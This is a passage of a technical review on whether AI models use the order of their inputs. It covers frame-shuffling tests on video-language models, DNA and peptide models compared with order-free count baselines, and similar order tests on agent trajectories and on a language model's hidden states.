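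## Whether current video-language models use the order of frames

A video-language model samples frames from a video, turns them into vectors and gives these in sequence, along with a question, to a language model that produces the answer. Most of these models are far larger than the BERT and CLIP networks used in much of the earlier research. Shuffling the frames reduced the accuracy of older action classifiers only a little on datasets where objects and scenery reveal the action, but much more on datasets whose labels distinguish, for instance, opening something from closing it.

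### Benchmarks that models can answer from shuffled frames

In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024. They report that both versions kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine question-answering benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. The smaller version kept 98.6% on MVBench, a broad set of 20 tasks, and 83.7% on TVBench, whose designers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer from a single frame, shuffled frames or the text alone. The larger version was only slightly more sensitive to order.

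These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because they include correct guesses. The smaller version scored 45.3% on TVBench with ordered frames, so keeping 83.7% of that leaves about 38%. Guessing would give about 31.5% (Rahman, 2026, *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*). The model therefore lost about half its advantage over chance on the benchmark that most needs order.

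Ahn and colleagues also rearranged whole events instead of single frames. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet videos of three to six events and asked what order the events appeared in. On one dataset, GPT-4o got 40.8% of the sequences right in the original videos and 2.1% after the events were rearranged. When it got the original right and the rearranged version wrong, it gave the same order both times in 80% of cases. Across the three models and two datasets, this figure ranged from 78% to 93%. When a video of someone making a campfire began with the ashes, GPT-4o still put them last. This is a shortcut in the strict sense, because the question asks for the order shown and the models often gave the usual order.

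GPT-4o did much better when no order was more plausible than another. The researchers joined unrelated short clips and asked models to list the actions in sequence. With four clips, GPT-4o got the whole sequence right in 80% of cases and people in 85%. With eight, GPT-4o scored 52% and people 80%. The smaller LLaVA-OneVision scored only 23% with four clips and 0.3% with eight, although it named about 80% of the actions correctly at both lengths. It recognised the content but could not put it in order, which is a limitation of the model. GPT-4o could often follow the order, but it gave too much weight to what usually happens.

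### Facial expressions and early signs of danger

Emotion recognition seems to depend on the order of frames, because expressions change over time. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) compared eight video-language models with two specialised video encoders that take no text as input. The table shows F1 scores on two collections of clips: MAFW, which covers 11 emotions, and DFEW, which covers seven.

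| Model | MAFW, ordered | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, ordered | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.565 | 0.480 |
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 0.399 | 0.335 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.376 | 0.363 | 0.601 | 0.578 |

Shuffling the frames lowered the specialised encoders' scores by six to nine points, about 15% of their scores. None of the eight video-language models lost more than 2.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the architecture of these models makes them treat a video as an unordered set of frames.

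Their results don't support a conclusion that strong. On DFEW, Gemini did slightly better with shuffled frames than either specialised encoder did with ordered ones, so a model can reach that level of accuracy without using order. The specialised encoders had also trained on ordered clips of the same kind, so some of their drop in accuracy may have occurred because shuffled faces were unfamiliar.

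The models also received frames at a low rate, such as one per second. Brief expressions last between a quarter and half a second, so much of the movement was missing before any shuffling. When Qwen2.5-VL described the skipped frames in words and then received these descriptions between the frames, its F1 score rose from 0.245 to 0.273 on MAFW and from 0.455 to 0.482 on DFEW. Adding frames helped up to about five per second, but accuracy fell beyond that, so the models evidently have trouble with dense video as well.

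*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict danger from the part of a video before an incident. Its 1,648 clips cover car crashes, protests, arson and ship collisions. They report that shuffling or reversing the frames lowered scores by only 1% to 3%, but some scores rose. For car crashes, the average F1 score was 0.67 with ordered frames and 0.68 with shuffled or reversed ones. For arson, it rose from 0.57 to 0.59 after shuffling, but random guessing scored 0.53, so the score had little room to fall.

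Models generally did about as well with the last frame alone as with the whole clip, which explains why order made so little difference. People scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so the clips contain far more information than the models extract. But nobody tested people on the shuffled clips, and people might have done well by noticing details in single frames. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini's most common error was missing or misreading visual cues, which happened in 57% of the failures they examined. These results are good evidence that the models perceive the clips poorly, but we can't learn much from them about whether the task needs order.

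### Questions on which shuffling hurts

Averages over a whole benchmark hide large differences between questions. Rahman studied TempCompass, which has 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 short videos. He measured how many points models gained from seeing the full video instead of one frame, and how many they gained from seeing the frames in order instead of shuffled. The table gives averages for several sizes of two open model families, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL.

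| Subject of the question | Gain from several frames (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) | Gain from order (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an object's appearance | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
| Order of events | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Type of action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
| All questions | 22 / 21 | 17 / 15 |

A video of a colour changing from pink to blue contains the same frames as one of it changing from blue to pink, so a model can only tell them apart by the order of the frames. Seeing several frames helps models answer questions about speed, but the order of those frames hardly matters. On questions about the type of action, models scored about 50% without seeing any frames, compared with 29% for guessing. A benchmark made up mostly of such questions would make the same models appear not to use order.

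*Moment-Video* separates the effect of frame order from the effect of seeing an event. For this benchmark, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about events that usually last less than a second, such as a ball changing direction. They tested three models on all the questions with the frames shuffled, and on 300 of the questions with the frames that showed the decisive event removed. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B, InternVL3.5-30B and Gemma-4-31B, in that order.

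| Task | After shuffling | After removing the event |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing whether or what event occurred | +0.7 / +0.7 / +1.5 | −12.5 / −10.0 / −15.0 |
| Counting events | −10.4 / −3.4 / −9.1 | −15.5 / −6.3 / −7.0 |
| Describing how an event unfolded | −8.4 / −1.6 / −2.6 | −14.1 / −7.6 / −14.1 |
| Inferring its consequence | −5.9 / −4.7 / −3.5 | −19.2 / −11.5 / −11.5 |
| All questions | −7.9 / −2.4 / −5.2 | −15.0 / −7.7 / −10.7 |

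Shuffling the frames didn't hurt the models' ability to notice an event, which requires only a frame that shows it. The small gains amount to one or two questions out of 135. Shuffling hurt counting most in two of the three models. Frames of a raised and a lowered arm could come from one wave or from five, and shuffling can make a single movement look like several. The losses on questions about consequences are less certain, because there were only 85 such questions and each model lost three to five correct answers.

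The losses in percentage points are small partly because the scores started low. Qwen fell from 27.3% to 19.4%, losing more than a quarter of its correct answers, and InternVL lost about an eighth. People answered 84% of a sample correctly. When open models received up to eight frames per second, reviewers judged that the frames contained enough evidence for at least 278 of 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. Some of the benchmark's tasks clearly require order, and the models are poor at using both order and evidence that appears only briefly.

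Newer models seem to use order more than LLaVA-OneVision did. When *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the frames of TVBench, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 56.1% to 37.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 53.9% to 41.2%. LLaVA-OneVision's shuffled score was about 38%, so most of the newer models' improvement on this benchmark disappears when the frames are shuffled. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled frames differently. Reversing the frames lowered the newer models' scores further, to 28.9% and 31.9%, probably because the models often described the reversed events.

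### How order reaches the model

Developers have put much effort into position labels, the numbers that tell a model where each frame stands in time. Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, tested how much these labels contribute. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions from TempCompass and created two conflicts between the labels and the sequence in which the frames entered the model. With four frames, the inputs were:

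- labels reversed: frames 1, 2, 3, 4 with labels 4, 3, 2, 1
- frames reversed: frames 4, 3, 2, 1 with labels 4, 3, 2, 1.

When the frames are reversed, each keeps its true label, so a model that relied on labels could still recover the order. But reversing the frames lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 15.5 points on multiple-choice questions. Reversing the labels lowered it by 1.1 to 1.8 points across the four question formats.

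The model must therefore get most of its information about order from the sequence itself. It can do this because the causal mask lets each frame attend to earlier frames but not to later ones. Shi and colleagues traced how this information moves through the model by blocking attention in groups of layers. Blocking attention between frames hurt performance most around layer 10, and blocking attention from the question to the frames hurt it most around layer 15. When the question could attend only to the last frame, performance usually fell by less than two points, compared with more than eight when it could attend only to the first. The last frame can attend to all the others, so it can carry a summary of the whole sequence.

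These results agree with the earlier finding that language models with a causal mask can learn order without position embeddings. They also count against Agarwal and colleagues' claim that the mask fails to convey order. A model can receive order through the mask and still give the same emotion label for every arrangement.

Rahman found an exception in Molmo2, which lets the parts of all frames attend to one another in both directions, with no mask separating earlier frames from later ones. He reversed the frames while keeping their original labels, then compared each answer with the correct answers for both the forward and the backward video, to distinguish a model that follows the reversed frames from one that simply makes errors. Qwen3-VL, which has a causal mask, gave the answer for the backward video at 2.4 times the rate expected from guessing. Molmo2 described the forward events, although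 it had not been shown the frames in that order. When Rahman gave it the same backward frames with matching labels, it described the backward events correctly.

Causal masks and position labels can therefore both convey order. The mask doesn't fully determine which one a model uses, since PerceptionLM, a third family with a causal mask, fell between the other two. Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the mask. The comparison still shows that reversing the labels may do little to one model and change the other's answer completely. If a researcher shuffled the frames but left their original labels attached, Molmo2 might keep many of its answers because it was using the order given by the labels.

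Both families also tended to answer as if events ran forwards. Rahman showed seven models backward clips presented as ordinary videos. For six of them, between 59% and 75% of the errors were the correct answer for the forward video, compared with about 37% if errors had been random. This resembles GPT-4o's mistake with the campfire, and it means some failures on reversed video come from a tendency that usually gives the right answer.

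### Rewarding correct answers

If models can receive order but often make little use of it, training might change that. Sadhu and Cooper trained four open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. One training set came from CLEVRER, a collection of simulated collisions with questions about causes and effects. Another had puzzles made from real videos, such as putting shuffled groups of frames back in order, and a third mixed the two.

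In 38 of the 41 comparisons described earlier, the interval for the advantage of true order included zero. But the test sets had only 105 to 306 questions, so many of these comparisons could easily have missed an advantage of five points. Some of the 41 also tested models before training, so not all of them reflect an attempt to teach order.

One trained model improved in the intended way. After training on CLEVRER questions, Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 16.2% to 35.2% with ordered frames but only from 20.0% to 22.9% with shuffled ones. After training on the puzzles, however, the same model scored 50.5% with ordered frames and 49.5% with shuffled ones, so the largest improvement in accuracy came with almost no advantage from order. Some of that improvement probably came from better answer formatting, because the untrained model had scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

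The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training on the same questions, training Qwen3-VL-8B three times with each method. Supervised training raised accuracy on a new CLEVRER test from 60.7% to 71.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 67.4%. The advantage from order was 2.8 points smaller after reinforcement learning, but the interval included zero, running from 6.6 points smaller to 0.9 points larger. Neither method requires a model to use order if it can get the answer another way.

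### Labels that cannot be read from unordered frames

Luan and colleagues built the requirement for order into the labels. They call training data "order-necessary" for two labels, c and c′, if for every question

P(unordered frames | c) = P(unordered frames | c′).

This extends the idea of a minimal pair from two individual videos to a whole dataset.

The simplest way to satisfy this condition is to reverse a clip. A clip of an object speeding up shows it slowing down when played backwards, and the frames are the same. The researchers generated such pairs for speed, direction and which of two objects starts moving first. Constant speed has no opposite, so they matched the start, end and path of the movement to those in the other clips. For counting, an object moved back and forth over the same stretch in every clip, so its positions gave almost no information about the number of cycles.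 The methods for constant speed and counting only approximate the condition.

They then trained three models on 4,000 artificial clips, adjusting a small set of added weights in the language model and leaving the image encoder unchanged. The main test was TOMATO, which has 1,484 questions about motion that are meant to be impossible to answer from a single frame. The table shows accuracy on the 1,385 questions used for the shuffling test.

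| Model | Ordered | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after ORDO | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after ORDO | 48.6% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The trained models lost between 24 and 30 points when the frames were shuffled or reversed, compared with about 9 for the original models. They lost more because training had raised their scores on correctly ordered frames but hardly changed their scores on altered ones. On questions with an opposite answer, such as "accelerating" and "decelerating", they chose that opposite for reversed clips in 54.5% and 47.3% of cases, compared with 19.9% and 25.8% for the original models. This is better evidence that the trained models use frame order than the losses alone, because confusion would not make a model favour the opposite answer.

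As a control, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B on the same clips with each clip's frames shuffled. On TOMATO's questions about speed, both the control and the ORDO model answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" about two thirds of the time, up from 9% before training. These answers were correct 96% of the time for the ORDO model but only 55% for the control, so the similar change in answers was misleading: the control had learned which answers to expect without learning to tell them apart.

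Another comparison kept the artificial clips in order and changed only the questions. Training with questions that could be answered from unordered frames raised Qwen3.5-9B's average over four motion benchmarks by 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for ORDO. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.4 points with these questions and gained 4.9 with ORDO. Ordered video alone was therefore not enough to produce ORDO's gains. When extra cues revealed some of the labels, the two models still gained 5.7 and 4.4 points, so data can be useful even if only part of it requires order.

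Training the model to solve puzzles about order worked less well. Training Qwen3.5-9B to identify the arrangement of three shuffled segments added 3.0 points, and training it to tell forward from backward footage added 0.1, with the training loss still at the level of guessing. Sadhu and Cooper also got weak results from similar puzzles, although their models, data and training method differed.

With ORDO, average scores fell slightly on MotionBench, one of four motion benchmarks, and counting repeated movements there got between 4 and 9 points worse. The shuffled control also lost 7.8 points on counting, so learning order is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers had the four motion benchmarks in mind when they chose what to train on, which makes large gains less surprising. Results on TimeBlind, a set of video minimal pairs that they had not used in the design, are more persuasive. Qwen3.5-9B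 rose from 25.0% to 42.7%, where guessing would give 6.25%, and all the models fell to between 4% and 11% with shuffled frames.

### What the probes found before and after training

Luan and colleagues tested whether ORDO taught the models something new by probing the models' internal vectors on 164 TOMATO clips of objects speeding up or slowing down. Guessing would score about 50%. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers.

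Before training, Qwen3.5-9B chose the correct answer only 52% of the time. A probe on the vector at the position where the model begins its answer was 83% accurate at layer 4, but only 60% accurate at the final layer. After training, the probe's accuracy stayed at 85% through the final layer, and the model chose correctly 90% of the time. This supports the third view, that the original model represented the change in speed but lost that information before answering.

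The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-VL. Before training, a probe reached 80% on the vectors for its frames, but no more than 62% at the answer position. The frame probe received these vectors joined in the correct order, so it could have detected the change in speed by comparing early frames with late ones, which the model itself may not have done.

Before training, the probes recovered less from Molmo2, reaching at most 61% on its frames and 66% at the answer position. After training, they reached 86% and 89%, and the model chose the correct answer 90% of the time. Luan and colleagues infer that training created a new representation, which would support the first view. But they averaged each frame's vectors over the picture and used a linear probe, so they may have missed information in another form. With only 164 clips, each figure also has a margin of error of about seven points.

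Removing up to 16 of the directions that the probes used changed the models' choices by no more than 1.2 points, about as much as removing random directions did, so the probes don't identify what the models used. The success of such light training is more informative because it shows that the image encoder, which stayed fixed, hadn't discarded all the motion. An encoder may do that when it learns to predict its own future vectors.

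### Separating the benchmark from the model

General video benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model uses order. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested whether nine reward models, which judge the quality of generated videos, preferred an original video to a shuffled copy. The correlations between the models' rankings on this test and their rankings on five published benchmarks, including TempCompass, ranged from −0.15 to 0.37. None was statistically significant, but with only nine models, a correlation would have had to be about 0.7 to reach significance. Many benchmark questions also don't require the whole video. In an audit of 88 benchmarks, *Video-Index* (2026) reports that 32 frames from one random tenth of each video preserved 75% of the accuracy on Video-MME, a widely used general test.

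Models trained on event order can show clearer signs of using it. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) trained models to judge whether statements about a video are true. Shuffling the frames moved their scores on statements about order towards chance. Reversing the frames moved those scores below chance, which indicates that the models followed the reversed events. Scores on statements about content changed less.

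The emotion and risk datasets still lack an experiment that compares a video-language model trained on ordered clips with the same model trained on shuffled clips. The experiment should cover several frame rates, because sampling only a few frames can leave out the movement that makes order useful. People should also label the shuffled clips, because how much they rely on order can't be inferred from their high scores on ordered clips.

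To compare training methods, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same questions that require frame order, one with supervised training and another with rewards for correct answers. A third copy would receive rewards on questions that can be answered from unordered frames. If both methods work on the first set of questions and rewards fail on the second, the labels are the main problem. The test should include real footage, because ORDO's gains shrank to 2.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B when the models were trained only on altered real videos.

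## Whether learned representations add anything to an order-free count

A classifier given only the counts of the elements in each sequence can sometimes match the accuracy of one given a model's vectors. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the structure of its domain, such as the rules by which DNA controls genes, though developers often present it as evidence of this. A stricter test measures how much accuracy improves when the vectors are added to the counts. If the classifier is 85% accurate both with and without the vectors, they add nothing on that task, however much information they contain about the sequences.

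Even if a model performs better with learned vectors than with counts, this doesn't prove that the vectors contain information missing from the counts. They may only make the same information easier to use, an effect that V-usable information accounts for.

### DNA models and six-letter words

DNA foundation models are large networks trained on raw DNA, usually to predict hidden or upcoming letters, so that other researchers can reuse the vectors they produce. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi tested five of these models on 57 classification datasets in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026). Typical tasks are recognising promoters, where a cell starts reading a gene, and splice sites, where it cuts the gene's RNA copy.

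The researchers compared the models with the frequencies of all 4⁶ = 4,096 possible six-letter words, counted by sliding a six-letter window along the sequence one letter at a time. These counts don't record where in the sequence a word occurs, but they keep the order of letters within each word, so they are a stronger baseline than a bag of single letters.

For the main test, the researchers averaged each model's final-layer vectors over the sequence to get one vector, called an embedding. They trained one random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the counts alone and another on the counts joined to the embedding:

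gain = MCC(counts and embedding) − MCC(counts alone).

MCC is a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Model | Datasets on which counts beat the embedding | Average gain from adding the embedding to the counts | Datasets improved | Embedding predictable from counts (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 of 57 | +0.072 | 46 of 57 | 0.51 |
| Caduceus | 26 of 57 | +0.022 | 35 of 57 | 0.71 |
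| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | −0.016 | 18 of 57 | 0.75 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | −0.034 | 18 of 57 | 0.19 |
| Evo2 | 52 of 57 | −0.075 | 8 of 57 | 0.17 |

Only NTv3's embedding improved predictions much when added to the counts. The other embeddings helped slightly or made predictions worse, even though the classifier still had all the counts. The losses probably come from the random forest, which considers a random selection of features at each branch. Evo2's embedding has 1,920 numbers, nearly a third of all the features, so the forest may have considered useful counts less often. However, NTv3's embedding helped even though it has 1,536 numbers.

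The scores also depend on how the researchers extracted the vectors. Taking the largest value in each dimension instead of the average raised Evo2's mean score from 0.245 to 0.295, still far below the score for the counts. The researchers didn't fine-tune any of the models, so the results don't show what the models could learn from the tasks.

The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis, which removed from each embedding whatever the counts could predict. For each model, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict the embedding from the counts, then subtracted the prediction:

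residual = embedding − prediction from counts.

The counts predicted the embeddings of Evo2 and DNABERT-2 worst, which left these models with the largest residuals, yet they added the least to the counts. A large residual may not contain structure that the counts miss. It can consist of noise, or of combinations of counts that a linear regression can't capture, such as the product of two word frequencies. A classifier given only NTv3's residual did about as well as one given the counts, with a median difference of −0.002. Civale and colleagues therefore give more weight to the test that joins the embedding to the counts.

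### A shuffle that preserves every six-letter word

An ordinary shuffle of DNA changes the word counts as well as the word order. To separate the two, the researchers rearranged each sequence while keeping the count of every six-letter word the same.

Different strings can contain the same two-letter words. For example, ACTAGAT contains AC, CT, TA, AG, GA and AT. If each letter is a point and each word is an arrow, so that AC is an arrow from A to C, the string is a route that follows every arrow exactly once, called an Eulerian path. The route starts at A, goes round the loop through C and T, then round the loop through G, and finally to T. Taking the loops in the other order gives AGACTAT, which has the same six words.

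For six-letter words, the points are five-letter strings, and each word is an arrow from its first five letters to its last five. A different route exists only if some five-letter strings recur in suitable places, so some sequences cannot be rearranged. The researchers left these unchanged, which means the average effect may understate how much order matters.

They ran this test on three of the models, using a linear classifier on the embeddings. When they trained the classifier on the original sequences, NTv3's average MCC fell by 0.143 after shuffling, HyenaDNA's by 0.063 and DNABERT-2's by 0.024. When they retrained it on shuffled sequences, the losses shrank to 0.079, 0.030 and 0.013. Nearly half of NTv3's original loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test sequences. The rest is evidence that its embeddings contain useful information about how the words are arranged.

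HyenaDNA's embeddings also changed with the order of the words, which affected its predictions. Yet adding them to the counts did not improve accuracy on average. This may be partly because the embedding is a poorer record of the words themselves than the counts are, and the order it captures makes up for only some of that loss. The two tests also used different kinds of classifier, so a linear one might have shown a small gain where the random forest did not.

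### The placement of regulatory elements

The 57 datasets don't show which arrangements matter. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) uses *E. coli* promoters, whose layout biologists know well. The cell's reading machinery binds to two short motifs, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. A mutation in the second motif weakens the promoter. A stretch rich in A and T before the first motif can compensate, as can three extra letters just before the second, but each works only in that position.

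The benchmark has 650 sequences of 100 letters each. Its central control moves the compensated promoters' AT-rich stretch to between the two motifs, where it doesn't help. The control and the working version have the same letters and differ only in their order. The test counts how often a model assigns the working version a higher probability.

| Model | Compensated preferred to broken | Compensated preferred to misplaced control |
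|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo2 | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 54% | 40% |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% |
| Hand-built scorer, fixed positions | 100% | 98% |
| Hand-built scorer, relative positions | 100% | 92% |
| Hand-built scorer, no position rules | 63% | 56% |

With 50 misplaced controls, any result between about 36% and 64% is compatible with guessing, so none of the five networks showed a preference for the correct placement. Among the network results in the first column, only HyenaDNA's 63% remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The hand-built program without position rules, which searches for motifs anywhere, also scored 63%.

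Further tests suggest that the networks were responding to composition. Cheng and Zhang raised the share of A and T in the background from 30% to 80% without changing the motifs. The likelihoods rose with that share in all three models they report, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. Moving the AT-rich stretch after both motifs slightly lowered HyenaDNA's score but raised those of Evo2 and Caduceus. HyenaDNA also scored a gap of 14 letters between the motifs higher than the correct gap of 17.

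The hand-built programs have only about 100 parameters, and Cheng and Zhang take the programs' success as evidence that the networks lack suitable assumptions rather than capacity. But the programs passed because the researchers wrote in rules that biologists had already worked out. This is useful proof that the test can be passed, but it doesn't show that a network could learn the rules from raw DNA.

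The test is also demanding for HyenaDNA and Caduceus, which were trained on the human genome and so had little chance to learn how bacterial promoters work. Evo2 is a fairer case because its training data include bacteria, and it failed too.

Likelihood is also an indirect measure of what a model has learned about promoters. A model trained to predict letters has to estimate how common a sequence is, and a broken promoter may resemble ordinary DNA more than a working one does. Evo2's vectors might still distinguish correct from incorrect placement even though its likelihoods don't. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on those vectors and testing it on pairs with new background sequences.

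### Peptides as counts of atoms and amino acids

Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and researchers want to predict their properties, such as whether they kill bacteria. In *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction*, Adamczyk, Ludynia and Czech (2025) compared three ways of describing peptides. The simplest counts the amino acids. The second, called a fingerprint, counts small groups of atoms that extend at most two chemical bonds from a central atom. The third averages the vectors that ESM2, a language model trained on proteins, produces for a peptide.

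The fingerprints did best on five of seven benchmarks, and ESM2 did best on the other two. On Peptides-func, a dataset other researchers designed to require information from distant parts of a molecule, the fingerprints scored 74.6, compared with 73.1 for the best published network in the comparison, 69.8 for amino-acid counts and 66.0 for ESM2.

The researchers then trained and tested classifiers on sequences whose amino acids were fully shuffled. The second figure in each cell of the table gives the score for these classifiers. Scores are AUROC, where guessing gives 50, on AutoPeptideML and XUAMP, and F1 on the other two benchmarks.

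| Benchmark | Amino-acid counts | Fingerprints | ESM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPeptideML | 74.6 → 73.6 | 78.1 → 75.8 | 77.4 → 76.5 |
| BERT benchmark | 87.5 → 86.2 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 90.0 → 86.1 |
| PeptideReactor | 80.1 → 76.1 | 79.4 → 79.0 | 76.9 → 73.5 |
| XUAMP | 74.3 → 71.7 | 75.0 → 73.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |

Rearranging a sequence doesn't change its counts of single amino acids. The scores in the first column fell partly because count baselines typically also include pairs of neighbouring amino acids, so this baseline is only partly order-free.

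On the BERT benchmark and XUAMP, ESM2 led the counts by between two and three points before shuffling and lost the whole lead afterward, so its advantage there evidently depended on the order of the amino acids. On AutoPeptideML, ESM2 still led by about three points after shuffling, so its vectors must have helped in some other way. They may reflect chemical similarities between amino acids. A classifier that starts from plain counts has to learn those similarities from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

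Training on shuffled peptides and testing on ordered ones lowered scores much more on PeptideReactor. ESM2 lost 17.5 points and the counts lost 14.9, compared with 1.8 for the fingerprints. Adamczyk and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between training and test data. Such a mismatch is mild for text, but many PeptideReactor proteins are close relatives, such as variants of the same HIV protein, so their natural sequences share an arrangement that random shuffles almost never produce.

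In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether ESM2 could use order when a task required it. They relabelled the XUAMP peptides by whether they contained three lysines or three arginines in a row. After light fine-tuning, ESM2 reached an MCC of 0.993. The counts scored 0.616, probably because neighbouring pairs are strong evidence of such a run, and the fingerprints scored at most 0.270. The tasks themselves therefore mainly explain why ESM2 had little or no lead on most of the benchmarks. Its success here doesn't show that it has learned what such runs do in a living cell, because finding three identical letters in a row requires no knowledge of biology.

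### Biological reasoning models that rely on text

Some newer systems feed vectors from a biological foundation model, along with text, into a language model that generates an answer with an explanation. Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*

BioReason predicts which of 37 diseases a genetic variant causes. It receives Evo2's vectors for the DNA, along with text that names the gene and its biological pathway. Its accuracy was 84.7% with either the correct DNA or shuffled DNA. Shuffling changed 7% of its answers, but as many became correct as became wrong. When the researchers combined the DNA of one case with the text of another, the answer matched the case that the text came from 97.9% of the time. Removing the gene's name lowered accuracy more than any other change they tried.

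BioReason-Pro, which predicts what proteins do, was just as insensitive to its protein vectors. It scored 0.856 with the correct sequences and 0.855 with shuffled ones. It also received another program's predictions as text, and it followed these in 99.7% of conflicts.

Fang and colleagues found that linear probes could predict the correct answers from the Evo2 and ESM3 vectors in these two systems. The vectors therefore contained relevant information, though a probe can't show that a system uses it. They added almost nothing because the answer could already be inferred from the text. The simple baseline that a sequence model has to improve on here is a gene's name rather than a count.

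Other systems did depend on their sequences. ChatNT receives no such text, and shuffling the DNA reduced its accuracy on one kind of splice site from 98.8% to 50.2%. As on the grammar task CoLA, this drop could mean either that shuffling confused the model or that the model correctly rejected the shuffled inputs. Half of the test sequences weren't splice sites, so a model that rejected every shuffled input would score about 50%. Cell2Sentence-Scale identifies cells from a list of genes ranked by activity, so the order of its input shows which genes are more active. Shuffling the list lowered its accuracy from 44.6% to 35.1%.

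Across 42 saved versions of BioReason, further training raised accuracy without making the model more dependent on DNA. The researchers then trained it to name both the disease and the DNA letters that a variant had changed. After this training, shuffling the DNA lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points on the changed letters but by only 2 on the disease. The model had learned to use the sequence for the question that required it, but only on genomes it had seen in training.

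### Unordered records of what agents did

AI agents also produce sequences, in which each step is an action and the response to it. Whether the agent succeeded is a label for the whole sequence. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) predicted this label for three previous-generation models on three benchmarks, which cover customer service, software function calls and medical diagnosis.

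They grouped similar steps into numbered states, so each record became a list such as 4, 7, 7, 2. They then trained a small classifier for each task on about 33 records. One version received only the count of each state. The others also received runs of up to two or up to five consecutive states.

Averaged over the nine combinations of benchmark and model, the unordered states gave an AUROC of 0.847, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding runs of two gave 0.846, and adding runs of up to five gave 0.823. The longer runs lowered the AUROC in seven of the nine combinations, probably because few of them recur often enough in 33 records to be useful. The clearest exception was GPT-5-mini on function calls, where adding runs of two raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.948.

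The researchers also trained a transformer on many tasks at once. It had no position embeddings and averaged its output vectors, so it was permutation-invariant. It still matched or beat the classifiers trained for each task in eight of the nine cases. The exception was again GPT-5-mini on function calls.

In a smaller experiment on customer service, this transformer scored 0.906, compared with 0.803 without its attention layers. Combining information from different steps therefore worked much better than simply averaging them. This advantage did not come from the order of the steps, since the transformer had no position embeddings. Adding them lowered the full model's score to 0.814, and shuffling the steps then lowered it only to 0.811.

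The text of a step can still reveal what came before it, as when a message confirming a refund implies an earlier request for one. These results therefore show that the order of the steps added little once their full text was available, which is weaker than showing that it didn't matter what the agent did first.

### Hidden states on familiar and new questions

Each layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B updates the vector of every token. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) recorded all of these updates while the model processed a question and a possible answer, and placed them in one long sequence. They then trained an LSTM to judge from the sequence whether the answer was correct.

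An order-free network, trained for comparison, processed each update separately and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy on the dataset used for training and average accuracy on eight others.

| Training dataset | Order-free, same dataset | LSTM, same dataset | Order-free, other datasets | LSTM, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.90% | 89.10% | 72.75% | 76.34% |
| ARC-Challenge | 68.65% | 82.17% | 73.17% | 79.31% |
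| OpenBookQA | 89.00% | 90.80% | 72.70% | 76.83% |

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the order-free network was slightly ahead on familiar data and almost four points behind on new data. Someone who tested only on ARC-Easy would have concluded that the order of the updates didn't matter. On the harder ARC-Challenge, the LSTM was far ahead even on the dataset it had trained on, so its advantage isn't limited to new data.

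Damirchi and colleagues conclude that correct answers differ from incorrect ones both in which updates occur and in how those updates build on one another. That is plausible, but an LSTM and an averaging network differ in more than access to order, so retraining the LSTM on shuffled updates would be a closer comparison. Averaging also keeps some information about order, because Llama's vectors already reflect the order of the words.

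### Roles and deception in Werewolf

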